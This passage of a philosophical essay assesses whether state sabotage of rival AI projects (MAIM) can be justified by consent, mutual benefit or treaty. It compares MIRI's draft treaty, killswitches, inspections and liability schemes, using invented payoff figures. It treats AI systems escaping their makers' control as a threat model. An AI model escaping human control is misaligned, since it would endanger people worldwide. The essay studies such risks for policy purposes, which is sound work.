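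Equal power also creates a problem, because it gives the side in the right no advantage. In *Duels and War*, the political theorist Christopher Finlay recalls Samuel Johnson's complaint that in a duel the man in the right had no better chance than the man in the wrong. Finlay argues that the same is true of wars between equals. The just side can expect to win about half of them, and perhaps fewer, since the aggressor chooses when to fight. Sabotage is no more likely to stop the guilty, because a harmless medical project with poor security is easier to disable than a well-guarded bid for dominance.

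Finlay also suggests that such a practice might serve justice indirectly. Permitting states to fight in a narrow range of cases can keep them from abandoning the rules altogether. This is perhaps the contractarian theory's best argument for MAIM, since frightened governments may be less likely to launch missiles if they can disrupt a training run without being punished. But the argument only supports tolerating small disruptions, and MAIM's escalation ladder extends to physical strikes and a wider war.

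### The soldier's uniform

In *Killing in War* (2009), McMahan denies that soldiers lose any rights merely because a convention treats both sides alike. A man who walks through a dangerous neighbourhood at night accepts the risk of a mugging but does not give anyone permission to mug him. McMahan also imagines a Pole who enlists in 1939 and wears a uniform so that the Germans will shoot at him rather than at civilians. The Pole wants to uphold a convention that limits the killing, but he does not consent to being attacked.

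The second example has a close parallel in MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend placing data centres far from cities. A government that took this advice would make a strike less deadly without giving anyone permission to launch one.

Benbaji and Statman reply that the institution determines what people take on with a role, whatever they privately think. A couple who marry believing that marriage is indissoluble can still divorce on the terms the law provides. Someone who enlists likewise takes on the rights and duties that law and custom attach to soldiering, and by putting on a uniform he leads others to expect this. Even pressure need not undo the commitment. A man who enters a boxing ring because he desperately needs the money still cannot complain when his opponent hits him.

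Benbaji and Statman also argue that everyone gains from the rule that soldiers may fight without first judging whether their cause is just. McMahan thinks there would be fewer unjust wars if soldiers refused to fight in them. Benbaji and Statman expect that unjust governments would respond with more propaganda, while just governments would lose time persuading their own pilots and find it harder to bluff an aggressor.

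Even if this reply works for soldiers, it does not extend to data centres. Treaties and long custom define who is a soldier and what the enemy may do to him, but nothing comparable makes an AI project a legitimate target. Benbaji and Statman agree that a man who goes through a wedding ceremony is not married if he was deceived into thinking it would make him a Freemason. A government is in much the same position if it approves a data centre and its rivals later tell it that it has thereby joined a system of mutual sabotage.

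Their theory also holds the state that starts an unjust war responsible for the killing. They compare the soldier to an executioner who carries out a mistaken sentence. The state, not the executioner, violates the prisoner's right to life. This might excuse a hacker who disables a training run on orders, but it would not excuse the government that gave the orders, and a defense of MAIM has to justify what governments do.

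In *Disagreement by War*, Ripstein (2022) doubts that the theory works even for soldiers. He argues that if a state can make otherwise unjustified killings permissible, it should be able to do so alone, so it is not clear why it needs an agreement with other states. He also doubts that any agreement could make such killings permissible.

### The contract that states already have

Suppose, however, that agreements between states can change what they may do to one another. The leading states already have such an agreement. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Forcese's *Banning Force* calls the Charter "the closest thing to a constitution in international law and relations". The United States and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, are bound by this written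 promise, and a tacit practice of preventive strikes would have to displace it.

Contractarians let conventions override ordinary morality, but that does not commit them to accepting such a practice. Benbaji and Statman treat the Charter as a contract in which states gave up preventive war, including preventive wars that would have been permissible without it.

Benbaji illustrates the reasoning with a calculation borrowed from James Fearon. Two states quarrel over something worth 10,000. The weaker has a 30% chance of winning a war and would lose 2,000 by fighting it, so war is worth 0.3 × 10,000 − 2,000 = 1,000 to it. The stronger has a 70% chance and would lose 3,000, so war is worth 4,000 to it. If they divided the 10,000 peacefully, each could take what it expects from war and they could share the remaining 5,000, leaving both better off. They may still fight, because each has a reason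 to exaggerate its strength and neither believes the other. Both therefore do better if they give up the right to strike first.

Benbaji concedes that his argument depends on the states being able to divide whatever they are quarrelling over. A defender of MAIM can object that superintelligence does not meet this condition, because the winner takes everything. States cannot easily share dominance, but they can divide other things, such as how much computing power each may use and how fast each may advance. Bargaining over these would also give each state a way to avoid being dominated.

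Benbaji then asks why the contract should not make an exception for preventive wars that do more good than harm. He calls a preventive war "optimal" if

*h* < *pH*,

where *h* is the harm it does to innocent people, *H* is the harm that a later war would do, and *p* is the probability of that later war. Suppose that a strike would do 10 units of harm and the later war 100. The strike is optimal if the chance of the later war is above 10%. A government that puts the chance at 20% will think itself justified. If the true figure is 5%, the strike does twice as much harm as it prevents. States often make such errors, usually in their own favour, so an exception would bring back the uncertainty that the ban is meant to reduce. An invasion is much easier to identify.

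Benbaji follows this argument to a conclusion he admits is troubling. If state A is developing a threat to state B that is some way off but certain to be devastating, B still has no right to attack. If B attacks anyway, A may use force to defend itself, although A created the danger. This is very close to the case that MAIM's defenders care about most.

He allows that a state might be justified in breaking the contract in rare cases, just as a person may break a promise to protect something vital. One such case could be when a rival would otherwise be certain to dominate it. But this would excuse a breach in an emergency without creating a standing permission, so each act of sabotage would need its own defence, based on the danger it averted.

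A defender might argue instead that the contract does not protect a state that seeks dominance. Benbaji excludes "radically indecent" parties, such as an aggressor that denies its enemy's right to exist. A government that openly planned to rule the others might count as one. But he thinks aggressive intentions are rarely transparent. Most of what a rival can learn about an AI project concerns its capabilities.

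A new custom could also replace the old agreement. Benbaji observes that when a strong state breaks the rules, the law sometimes changes to permit what it did. The United States and China are strong enough to have this effect. But so far they have not tried to replace the Charter with a right of prevention. The United States described even its June 2025 strikes on Iran as collective self-defence, which the Charter already allows.

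The Charter also provides a procedure for prevention. Kaufman argues that preventive war can be morally justifiable if it is necessary and proportionate, but that under the Charter only the Security Council may use preventive force. The veto makes this procedure useless against the United States and China. This is a real gap in the Charter, but two parties who leave a gap in a contract have not thereby agreed to fill it by attacking each other. Article 2(4) does not forbid sabotage that falls short of force, however, so a tacit practice of such sabotage could develop alongside the Charter.

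### MAIM, a race and verified restraint

MAIM's defenders have a stronger case on mutual benefit, since they can argue that both states would be safer under it than in a race. But Benbaji and Statman also compare a rule with other feasible arrangements. Benbaji (2011), in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience*, claims that general acceptance of the present war convention is better for everyone than "any other feasible outcome". MAIM would have to be better than both an unrestrained race and a regime in which states hold back and can verify that their rivals are holding back too.

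The following table uses invented numbers to illustrate the value of each regime to either of two identical states. A disaster counts as a loss of 100, and for simplicity at most one disaster happens. Under MAIM there is a 30% chance of a mistaken attack, and half of such attacks lead to war.

| Regime | Benefits from AI | Chance of domination or loss of control | Chance of war | Expected value |
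|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 40 | 50% | 15% | −25 |
| MAIM | 25 | 20% | 15% | −10 |
| Verified restraint | 15 | 10% | 5% | 0 |

The ranking of the risks follows Barnett and Scher. They rate the risk of losing control as high in an American race for dominance, medium under mutual threats of sabotage, and low under a coordinated halt. They rate the risk of war as high in the first two cases and low under a halt. They favour a halt, so a defender of MAIM may well want different figures. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to put little weight on anything in their payoff tables except the order of the numbers, and the same applies to the figures here.

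In this example, each state gains 15 by moving from the race to MAIM, and would gain another 10 by moving to verified restraint. A defender of MAIM could truthfully tell both governments that it benefits them, and both could still reject it because verified restraint would benefit them more. Similarly, a tenant with a hole in her roof is better off with a tarpaulin over it, but she need not settle for the tarpaulin if her landlord can afford to mend the roof.

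How MAIM compares with the alternatives depends heavily on how often states attack by mistake. Without the risk of war, MAIM would be worth 25 − 20 = 5. It therefore beats the race if the chance of war is below 30%, but beats verified restraint only if that chance is below 5%. If half of all mistaken attacks lead to war, the chance of a mistaken attack must be below 60% for MAIM to beat the race and below 10% for it to beat verified restraint.

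Verified restraint also has to be feasible, and it may not be. Suppose an attempt at it succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise collapses into a race. The attempt is then worth −25(1 − *q*), which is better than MAIM only if *q* is above 60%. If a failed attempt leads back to MAIM instead, the attempt is worth −10(1 − *q*), which is better than MAIM whenever *q* is above zero, ignoring the effort and expense of trying. This supports Hendrycks and Khoja's case for MAIM as a stopgap until states can verify one another's restraint, but not for keeping it after that.

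Unlike the two states in the table, the United States and China are not identical. A leading state that expected to win the race and wanted the resulting dominance might prefer the race to both alternatives. MAIM would then fail the condition of mutual benefit even when compared with the race. The American government's statements about AI suggest that it may see its position roughly this way.

Benbaji and Statman accept that a rule can bind people even if a better one is possible. If driving on the left turned out to be slightly safer, people in a country that drives on the right would still have to keep right. Benbaji and Statman make this allowance for rules that people already follow, partly because major changes to established arrangements often do more harm than good. MAIM would be a major change to the established arrangement, which is the Charter's ban on force, so the allowance does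 not exempt it from comparison with verified restraint.

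## States and people who are exposed but have no threat of their own

The comparison between MAIM, a race and verified restraint covered only the effects on the United States and China. Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live elsewhere. A war over AI, a system that escaped its makers' control, or the loss of a data centre they rely on could harm any of them, but few of their governments could respond by sabotaging a frontier project. Most people in those two countries could also be harmed by an attack, and they command no hackers or missiles.

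The consent argument leaves all these people out because its first step is about what the leading states can do to each other. The appeal to an open permission does little better, since it doesn't help those who can't use the permission or resolve their complaints when others' use of it harms them. Similarly, a rule that lets every household tow cars from a shared driveway is no use to a neighbour without a tow truck, and it doesn't resolve her complaint if someone damages her fence while towing a car.

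### Hume's powerless creatures

A defender could reply that justice only concerns those who can hurt each other. Hume comes close to this view in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thinks the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us, and they could have no rights or property against us. In his theory, the rules of justice exist because they are useful, and they would be useless between parties so unequal.

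Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, explains that for Hume, justice applies among those who are vulnerable to each other, and humanity, or kindness, governs how they treat everyone else. If mutual vulnerability were the source of MAIM's legitimacy, the United States and China would owe each other justice but owe only kindness to a state like Bahrain, which has no threat of its own. Zagorac thinks kindness protects the weak poorly, partly because people can sympathize with anyone but mostly act to help those close to them.

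The creatures can understand how they are treated, even though they are powerless. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they are rational, so they can obey, give up their possessions and resent their inferior status. A government with no means of sabotage can likewise understand what its powerful neighbours are doing and protest at the United Nations, but on Hume's view those neighbours would have no duty of justice towards it.

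Hume did not offer this as an excuse for oppression. He complains that Europeans' superiority over the people he calls Indians tempted them to imagine they stood in this relation, and led them to abandon justice and even humanity. He also thinks justice extends further as separate societies come to depend on each other. This helps some small states, but not those without leverage, such as Malawi. Washington and Beijing both have something to lose by mistreating the Netherlands, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

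The philosopher Allen Buchanan criticized theories of this kind in "Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice" (1990; reprinted in part in Farrelly, *Contemporary Political Theory*, 2004). Under justice as reciprocity, people have rights only if they can contribute to a cooperative scheme or, in Hume's version, do harm. Buchanan points out that someone too disabled ever to contribute would have no right to support, even in a rich society. If the theory covered all rights, others could use her to test bullets without wronging her.

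Most people reject that conclusion. Buchanan contrasts justice as reciprocity with "subject-centered" justice, which bases rights on features of the person, such as her needs. Suppose sabotage deletes the records of a clinic in Nairobi. On the subject-centered view, the patients' complaint depends on what they have lost, not on whether Kenya could do the same to a clinic in Virginia.

His other objection is less obvious but applies better to MAIM. Whether a person can contribute depends on the scheme. Someone with dyslexia and a mild learning disability might be unable to take part in an economy that runs on written contracts, yet manage well among hunter-gatherers. Since people choose their schemes, we can ask whether the choice was just, but we cannot ask this under a theory that counts only the existing contributors.

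Which states count as powerful depends on how restraint is enforced. The Netherlands would be a leading power if states enforced it by withholding chipmaking machines, but it is mostly a bystander when they rely on sabotage. American export controls also help determine who can build a frontier project. So the leading states partly create the inequality that, on Hume's view, would excuse them from treating the others justly.

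Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes this objection but still places principles of reciprocity at the core of a just society, though he holds that no single principle is the whole of justice. A defender of MAIM could likewise say that mutual vulnerability settles what the United States and China may do to each other, while other principles protect everyone else. This is reasonable, and Buchanan allows that a joint venture can give its members special claims on one another. But the defender then concedes that an agreement between the leading states answers only their own complaints, since they cannot consent to harm on behalf of others.

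### Countries without frontier AI

Countries without frontier AI have a lot to gain from sabotage that works. A system that escaped American control would be as dangerous to Brazil as to China, and Brazil probably couldn't stop it. MAIM might also protect Brazil better than a single enforcer would, because it restrains more projects.

Suppose two leading states each have a project with a 10% chance of escaping control, and sabotage has an 80% chance of stopping a project in time. If nobody interferes, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If one state sabotages its rival's project and protects its own, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or about 12%. If each sabotages the other's, it is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. This is an advantage of symmetry, but it is unrelated to consent. The calculation also leaves out any war that the sabotage might start.

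Barnett and Scher rate the risks of losing control of AI and of misuse as lower under mutual sabotage than under today's loosely regulated development, but they rate the risk of war as high instead of medium. A country that fears a runaway AI system more than a great-power war might welcome that tradeoff, while a country that lies between the great powers might not.

Barnett and Scher note that mutual sabotage largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their systems from criminals and terrorists, but insecure enough for rival states to watch and disable them. If the leading states misjudge this balance, thieves could use a stolen system against any country, including those that had no say in how well it was guarded.

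Countries without frontier AI may also suffer attacks meant for someone else. Wolf (2023), in *Liberal Dependency Care Versus Subject-Centered Liberal Justice*, observes that healthy people have reason to insure each other against illness, but also to exclude people who are already ill, because this makes the insurance cheaper. Similarly, two leading states that fear retaliation might attack facilities in third countries rather than on each other's territory.

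*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that cloud data centres need not be in the country they serve. A state at war might therefore attack data centres in neutral countries far from the fighting to cut off its enemy's computing. The host would suffer damage because of a project it doesn't control. It could refuse to host foreign data centres, but would then lose the investment and perhaps its own access to computing power.

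Middle powers, countries with some influence but less than the leading states, do not appear to have taken public positions on MAIM. Writing about them mostly concerns how they can cope with AI that others build. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes them as "locked out" of the most powerful models, which makes it harder to prepare for a cyber crisis, and says they can either align with others or coordinate. Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that building international safety frameworks now falls to middle powers in Europe and Asia, along with Australia and Canada.

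The Council on Foreign Relations' *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* describes how the Netherlands began the REAIM summits on military AI in 2023 and how South Korea, Singapore and Spain have since helped to host them. This suggests that governments with no threat of their own want to help write the rules. Their silence about MAIM is even weaker evidence of consent than the leading states' silence, because nobody has offered them a role in it.

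### People who share the machines

Users of shared cloud services may be the people most likely to suffer from sabotage without knowing they were at risk. UNIDIR calls the 1 March drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. No public information shows whether those data centres were supporting military operations at the time. The same data centres often serve both armies and civilians, so a strike on one can interrupt services unrelated to the war.

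Cloud companies prepare for natural disasters, but UNIDIR notes that they do not design their data centres to withstand military attack. When the strikes took down two of Amazon's three clusters of data centres in the Emirates, even a careful customer who kept copies in two clusters chosen at random had a one-in-three chance of losing access to both.

Covert cyber sabotage can be much gentler, but it can also spread. Stuxnet infected computers in many countries but did little harm outside its target, because its makers had written it to damage only a particular kind of centrifuge installation. NotPetya, malware that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread in June 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies worldwide, including the shipping firm Maersk and the drugmaker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. A state practising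 MAIM would have good reason to limit the damage as Stuxnet's makers did, but its success would depend on skill and luck.

It could also mistake normal activity for a threat, as AI Frontiers warns, and pick the wrong target. A company that rents thousands of chips for a month to improve its weather forecasts could lose its work without learning why.

Some recommendations by Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce such harm. Placing data centres far from cities would protect people who might otherwise live nearby, a clear escalation ladder might keep disputes from becoming more severe, and more transparent data centres should reduce mistakes.

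Remote siting protects users much less than neighbours, because a hospital can depend on a data centre a thousand miles away. Keeping frontier projects off the machines that serve the public would help users more. UNIDIR similarly asks whether the duty to take feasible precautions for civilians requires states to physically separate civilian data centres from military ones. A desert site used only for training would protect both neighbours and users. It would also be an easy target, so defenders of MAIM have reason to recommend it. Companies may be less keen, because they could no longer freely move chips between training new models and serving customers.

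The companies have a weaker complaint than their customers. A firm that plans an intelligence recursion hopes to profit from it and understands the risk better than almost anyone. That makes the firm partly responsible for provoking the danger, which its customers are not, though it doesn't give a foreign government permission to wreck the firm's property.

The staff have less choice than the firm and could lose more. In an armed conflict, civilians can lose their protection from attack by taking a direct part in hostilities, and UNIDIR asks whether working at a data centre with both civilian and military uses could count as doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder covers attacks on facilities, not people, but in the Iranian case that Hendrycks and Khoja use as their analogy, Israel killed nuclear scientists in June 2025 as well as damaging buildings. If a project can resume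 elsewhere, its enemies have a reason to attack the people who know how to resume it. Engineers who foresee this danger can resign, but other staff, such as cleaners, may not know enough about what the machines are for to foresee it.

### Hostages and machinery

Schelling compared threatened populations to hostages to explain nuclear deterrence, and others used the same comparison to condemn deterrence. In *The Just War* (1968), the theologian Paul Ramsey imagined a holiday weekend when nobody died on the roads because every driver had found a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be a wicked way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly and no baby was harmed.

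Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), replied that people under nuclear deterrence, unlike the babies, lead ordinary lives. He still thought it immoral to threaten them, and defended deterrence only as a bad answer to a permanent emergency. Steven Lee developed the hostage objection in "The Morality of Nuclear Deterrence" (1985). He argued that criminal law deters a thief by threatening the thief, whereas nuclear deterrence is meant to control a government by threatening people who do not make its decisions.

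MAIM does much better here because it mainly threatens machinery. A threat to destroy Moscow works largely because Muscovites would die, but a threat to ruin a training run would deter just as well if nobody got hurt, so it does not use bystanders as a means. Bystanders may still suffer as a side effect, and the saboteur has to keep that harm small and justify it by the danger averted.

The hostage objection applies again near the top of the escalation ladder, where the conflict extends beyond AI. If China could no longer sabotage a well-protected American project and threatened the American power grid instead, it would be trying to pressure Washington by frightening people who had no part in the project, much as nuclear deterrence does. The better a state protects its AI projects, the more tempting such threats become to its rivals.

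Perhaps a government could accept these risks on its people's behalf, as governments often expose their citizens to danger for the sake of security. Britain took in American cruise missiles at Greenham Common in November 1983, which made the nearby town of Newbury a more likely Soviet target. The opposition Labour Party had campaigned against the missiles and lost the general election that June. People in Newbury might still have objected, but the government could fairly say that the missiles had been one of many issues it put to the voters.

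No leading state has done anything similar for MAIM. American voters could in principle remove a government that left data centres exposed as part of an understanding with Beijing, but they couldn't judge an understanding that was secret, or one under which both governments hid the sabotage. Chinese citizens have no competitive national elections, so they couldn't vote out a government over even a public one.

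Governments may also lack the authority to accept some risks on people's behalf. A trustee can put a family's money into risky shares but cannot sell the children's kidneys. Losing a training run is more like losing money, and a government could reasonably agree to that risk, especially if it compensated the company. Risking a nuclear exchange is more like selling the kidneys. The American government also cannot accept an interruption to a hospital in Dubai on behalf of the patients.

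### A standard that does not need everyone's consent

Outsiders might have reason to treat a regime as legitimate even if they never agreed to it. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Buchanan and Keohane offer a standard for deciding when they do, written for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. The standard is less demanding than justice, because refusing to support any institution until it was fully just would defeat the purpose of having a standard. Buchanan and Keohane also deny that the consent of states is enough, since many governments are undemocratic and violate their own citizens' rights.

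MAIM is only loosely an institution, because it has no officials or formal rules. But it does heavily penalize certain conduct, which is part of what Buchanan and Keohane mean by ruling. They think people have a reason to comply with a legitimate institution, or at least not to interfere with it, whether or not they approve of a particular rule, as someone does after joining a club and agreeing to follow its rules. Bahrain has no such reason under MAIM. It has good reason to welcome sabotage that stops a runaway system and to oppose sabotage that merely helps one rival get ahead, so it has to judge each case separately.

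In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions*, Karlsson Schaffer (2010) summarizes the standard as the ongoing consent of democratic states plus other criteria, such as not violating basic human rights. MAIM lacks that consent and has mixed results on the other criteria.

The first is minimal moral acceptability, which rules out institutions that persist in serious injustices. Briefly disrupting a training run would probably pass. Killing staff or cutting off hospitals would be much harder to defend, and a regime that treated such harm as routine would fail.

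Comparative benefit requires an institution to do better than the feasible alternatives. In the earlier example, a leading state gained 15 by moving from a race to MAIM and another 10 by moving from MAIM to verified restraint. Now take an outsider that faces the same disasters but gets only a fifth of AI's benefits:

| Regime | Outsider's benefits from AI | Expected loss from disasters | Expected value |
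|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | 8 | 65 | −57 |
| MAIM | 5 | 35 | −30 |
| Verified restraint | 3 | 15 | −12 |

The outsider gains 27 from the first move and 18 from the second. It has even more reason than the leading states to prefer MAIM to a race and to press for verified restraint if that is feasible.

Institutional integrity requires an institution's conduct to match its declared goals and procedures. MAIM is supposed to stop bids for dominance, so it would fail this test if states used it to slow their rivals' ordinary commercial AI. Covert operations make such abuse easy to hide.

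MAIM does worst on accountability. People affected by an institution should be able to find out what it does and challenge the terms on which it is held accountable. The transparency measures that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would let rivals inspect AI projects but wouldn't let anyone inspect the saboteurs. The hospital in Dubai could not find out which government had cut off its records, let alone ask that government to explain why. Buchanan and Keohane have elsewhere proposed an institution to hold states accountable for preventive force, so they evidently do not think that mutual vulnerability among the powerful makes such an institution unnecessary.

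### The treaty that non-nuclear states signed

States can agree to a regime that gives them a lower status than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gives a special status to states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. India, which tested its first device in 1974, has always called the treaty discriminatory and never joined. The cut-off date illustrates Buchanan's worry, because it made the existing distribution of power part of the terms of membership.

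But the non-nuclear members signed, and they received something in return. The treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges its members to pursue negotiations towards disarmament. International inspectors check the non-nuclear members' facilities under agreed rules. Members meet every five years to review the treaty, and a state can withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. About 190 states belong to the treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, which shows that states could refuse.

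Some states were less free than others to refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States put heavy pressure on South Korea, which depended on American protection and ratified the treaty in 1975. The treaty has also disappointed many of the states that accepted it. The nuclear powers still have their weapons, and in 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans them.

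Even so, a non-nuclear state can accuse the nuclear powers of breaking a promise. Egypt can cite the disarmament article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at every review conference. If Chinese sabotage of an American AI project took down a data centre that Egyptian banks use, Egypt could not make a similar accusation, because MAIM has no treaty or review conference.

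## What an explicit agreement would add

Egypt can accuse the nuclear powers of breaking a promise because they made one. A written agreement on AI sabotage would also give states promises to cite. It would settle whether they had consented, but it might settle little else.

Suppose the United States and China signed a one-sentence treaty allowing each to sabotage the other's bid for dominance. Both would clearly have consented, but they could still disagree about which AI projects were bids for dominance. The state that stood to gain from sabotaging a project would decide whether it qualified. Neither state would have to compensate the other for sabotaging a harmless project by mistake, and third parties who benefited from that project would never have agreed to the treaty. A better agreement would need terms on all of these points.

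### Ladders, inspectors and off-switches

Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. The original proposal suggests that states could agree on an escalation ladder, inspections and joint off-switches.

The escalation ladder does little to set a threshold for attack. Hendrycks and colleagues' example ranks attacks by severity, with missile strikes above hacks, but does not match them with kinds of AI project. A government that agreed to it would still not know what it had to do to avoid being attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague standards can work, since laws often use words like "reasonable". But when a lease lets a landlord enter at reasonable times, a court can decide whether midnight is reasonable. Under MAIM, the state considering an attack would itself decide whether the standard allowed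 it.

Inspections would at least give both sides the same facts. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might carry them out, because an AI inspector could report whether a site was creating a destabilizing model without revealing trade secrets. They admit this is speculative. But a clean report would not protect the site, because under MAIM any rival that still thought the project too risky could disable it. The parties could agree to treat the report as binding, but then the inspectors would make the decision instead of the rivals.

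Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches only in passing. The notes to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, describe one version, in which American and Chinese officials install "mutual killswitches" in large clusters of AI chips so that either country can permanently shut off the other's. Installing them would be much better evidence of consent than silence, because each state would be deliberately making itself vulnerable to its rival, like a ruler who hands over his son as a hostage. Switches could also spare bystanders if the clusters did not serve the public too.

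The effect of a shutdown switch depends largely on who must agree to use it. Suppose, as in the example of the four rivals, that China wrongly condemns 10% of harmless American projects and rightly condemns 70% of dangerous ones. If China can use the switch alone, it stops those same shares of projects. If the American government must also agree, it can prevent the mistaken shutdowns, but a government bidding for dominance would refuse the justified ones too. If China instead needs the agreement of an independent panel that is equally accurate but judges separately, the switch stops only 1% of harmless projects but also only 49% of dangerous ones. A compromise would be to let China pause a project for a few days by itself but require the panel's agreement to shut it down.

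### A treaty that authorizes sabotage

MIRI argues in *Refining MAIM* that states should draw their red lines much earlier than an intelligence recursion, around the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. The draft treaty sets numerical limits of this kind. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

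An express agreement improves most on MAIM by setting these limits. They measure the size of a training run, and according to the draft, nobody knows what size is dangerous. But a speed limit doesn't measure danger directly either, and a driver who exceeds it cannot complain that she was driving carefully. Under the draft, unauthorized development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A hospital that wanted to train a large medical model could apply for an exemption. If it went ahead without one, it could no longer complain that its rivals had mistaken a harmless project for a dangerous one.

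The enforcement clause, Article 12, is much looser. Any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies members must first try milder measures such as sanctions. But the attacking state judges whether the evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency.

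Article 12 of the draft treaty makes it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. Inspecting a suspected site requires approval from the Executive Council, which decides by consensus and initially consists of the United States and China, while an attack needs no vote. If China vetoed an inspection of a Chinese laboratory, the United States could still claim a right to bomb it. The draft's dispute procedure might prevent this. It requires a state under suspicion to acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, in the hope that other members will wait.

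The draft does more for the victim after an attack. As soon as security permits, the attacker must publish a statement identifying its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. The Council then reviews the attack. If it finds the attack unjustified, it can impose extra monitoring on the attacker, require it to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. None of these measures compensates the victim. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to recuse itself from its own case, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, but Brazil could not.

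### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that the United States adopt this as official doctrine. Nobody would have to judge how dangerous a project was, because no project would justify an attack. The two governments would not need anyone else's consent, because each would be restricting only its own actions. But they would have to agree on what counts as preempting, since China might say that American chip controls already count.

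The pledge would not remove the dangers that MAIM is supposed to address. If an American project were about to escape control, the pledge would forbid China to stop it. Mazarr accepts that AI systems may slip out of control and do serious harm, but he thinks the remedy is for countries to become more resilient, not to attack a rival's AI. He also admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he sees the pledge as a baseline for further measures. A government that believed its rival was days away from dominance would probably break the pledge. But its rival could then accuse it of breaking a promise, which nobody could do under MAIM.

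### Making attackers answer for mistakes

In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), Buchanan and Keohane reject both a complete ban on preventive force and a right of each state to decide for itself when to use it. They propose that a government wanting to attack first present its case to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body check afterward whether its claims were true. If they were false, the government would face penalties such as paying compensation. If they were true, governments that had opposed the attack would have to bear some of its costs. If the Security Council failed to act responsibly, the government could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would hold it accountable in a similar way.

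Liability for mistakes would give governments a reason to demand better evidence. Let *B* be what a state gains by stopping a dangerous project, *C* what an attack costs it, *L* what it has to pay if the project turns out to be harmless, and *p* the probability that the project is dangerous. Attacking is worthwhile if *pB* is greater than *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that *p* has to exceed

(*C* + *L*) / (*B* + *L*).

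Suppose that *B* is 100 and *C* is 1. If the state pays nothing for mistakes, it has reason to attack when the chance that the project is dangerous is above 1%. If it has to pay 50 for a mistake, the chance must be above 34%. None of the other proposals creates this kind of incentive, which would work even if governments cared only about themselves.

Outside review of sabotage would be hard to apply to the leading states. China could veto an American request to sabotage a Chinese project and, having seen the request, move or hide the project. The coalition of democracies would avoid the veto, but the United States could then seek permission to attack China from a body in which China had no vote. An impartial body might also struggle to establish afterwards what the project would have produced. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons, but nobody can finish a ruined training run to see its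 result. The run's records might still show whether AI systems had been designing their own successors.

The four proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | Who decides on an attack | Evidence required | Who answers for mistakes | Can states attack a non-member? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM with inspections and off-switches | Each rival | No fixed standard, though inspections would help | Nobody | Yes, since there is no membership |
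| MIRI's draft treaty | Each member, with a review afterwards | "Credible evidence", as the attacker judges it | The attacker, if the Council agrees | Yes |
| Mazarr's pledge | Nobody, since the parties give up attacks on each other | None, since no evidence would justify an attack | A state that breaks its promise, with no set penalty | The pledge does not cover this |
| Buchanan and Keohane's scheme | The Security Council or a coalition of democracies | A case presented beforehand and checked afterwards | The attackers, or those who wrongly opposed them | Yes |

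### States that refuse to sign

If India declined to join MIRI's treaty, members would deny it the large clusters of chips that they keep under supervision themselves, and could attack any Indian project they thought was heading for superintelligence. Joining and later withdrawing would not avoid this. The draft requires a state to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters before it leaves, and members may still attack it afterwards. The notes cite the Security Council's 2006 sanctions on North Korea, which had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a precedent. But North Korea was still a member of the United Nations and had accepted the Security Council's authority by joining, whereas India would not have accepted the authority of the treaty's Executive Council.

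Consent therefore cannot justify an attack on India. The draft appeals instead to self-defence under the UN Charter, which might justify stopping a project that was about to kill everyone. But the members would have had that right without the treaty. David Abecassis, who helped write the draft, describes it as a "defensive military coalition" of former rivals. The coalition would differ from an ordinary alliance such as NATO, whose members promise to help one another after an armed attack, because it could act against a country for building something.

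The treaty would be partly one-sided, because its members could stop India's projects while India had no right to interfere with theirs. However, the members would also have halted their own advance towards superintelligence and opened their data centres to one another. This would give them a better answer to India's complaints, just as a town that quarantines travellers during an epidemic has a better answer if its own residents are staying indoors. But the United States and China would jointly control the exemptions from the limits, and they would lose that answer if they used the exemptions to continue towards superintelligence while stopping everyone else.

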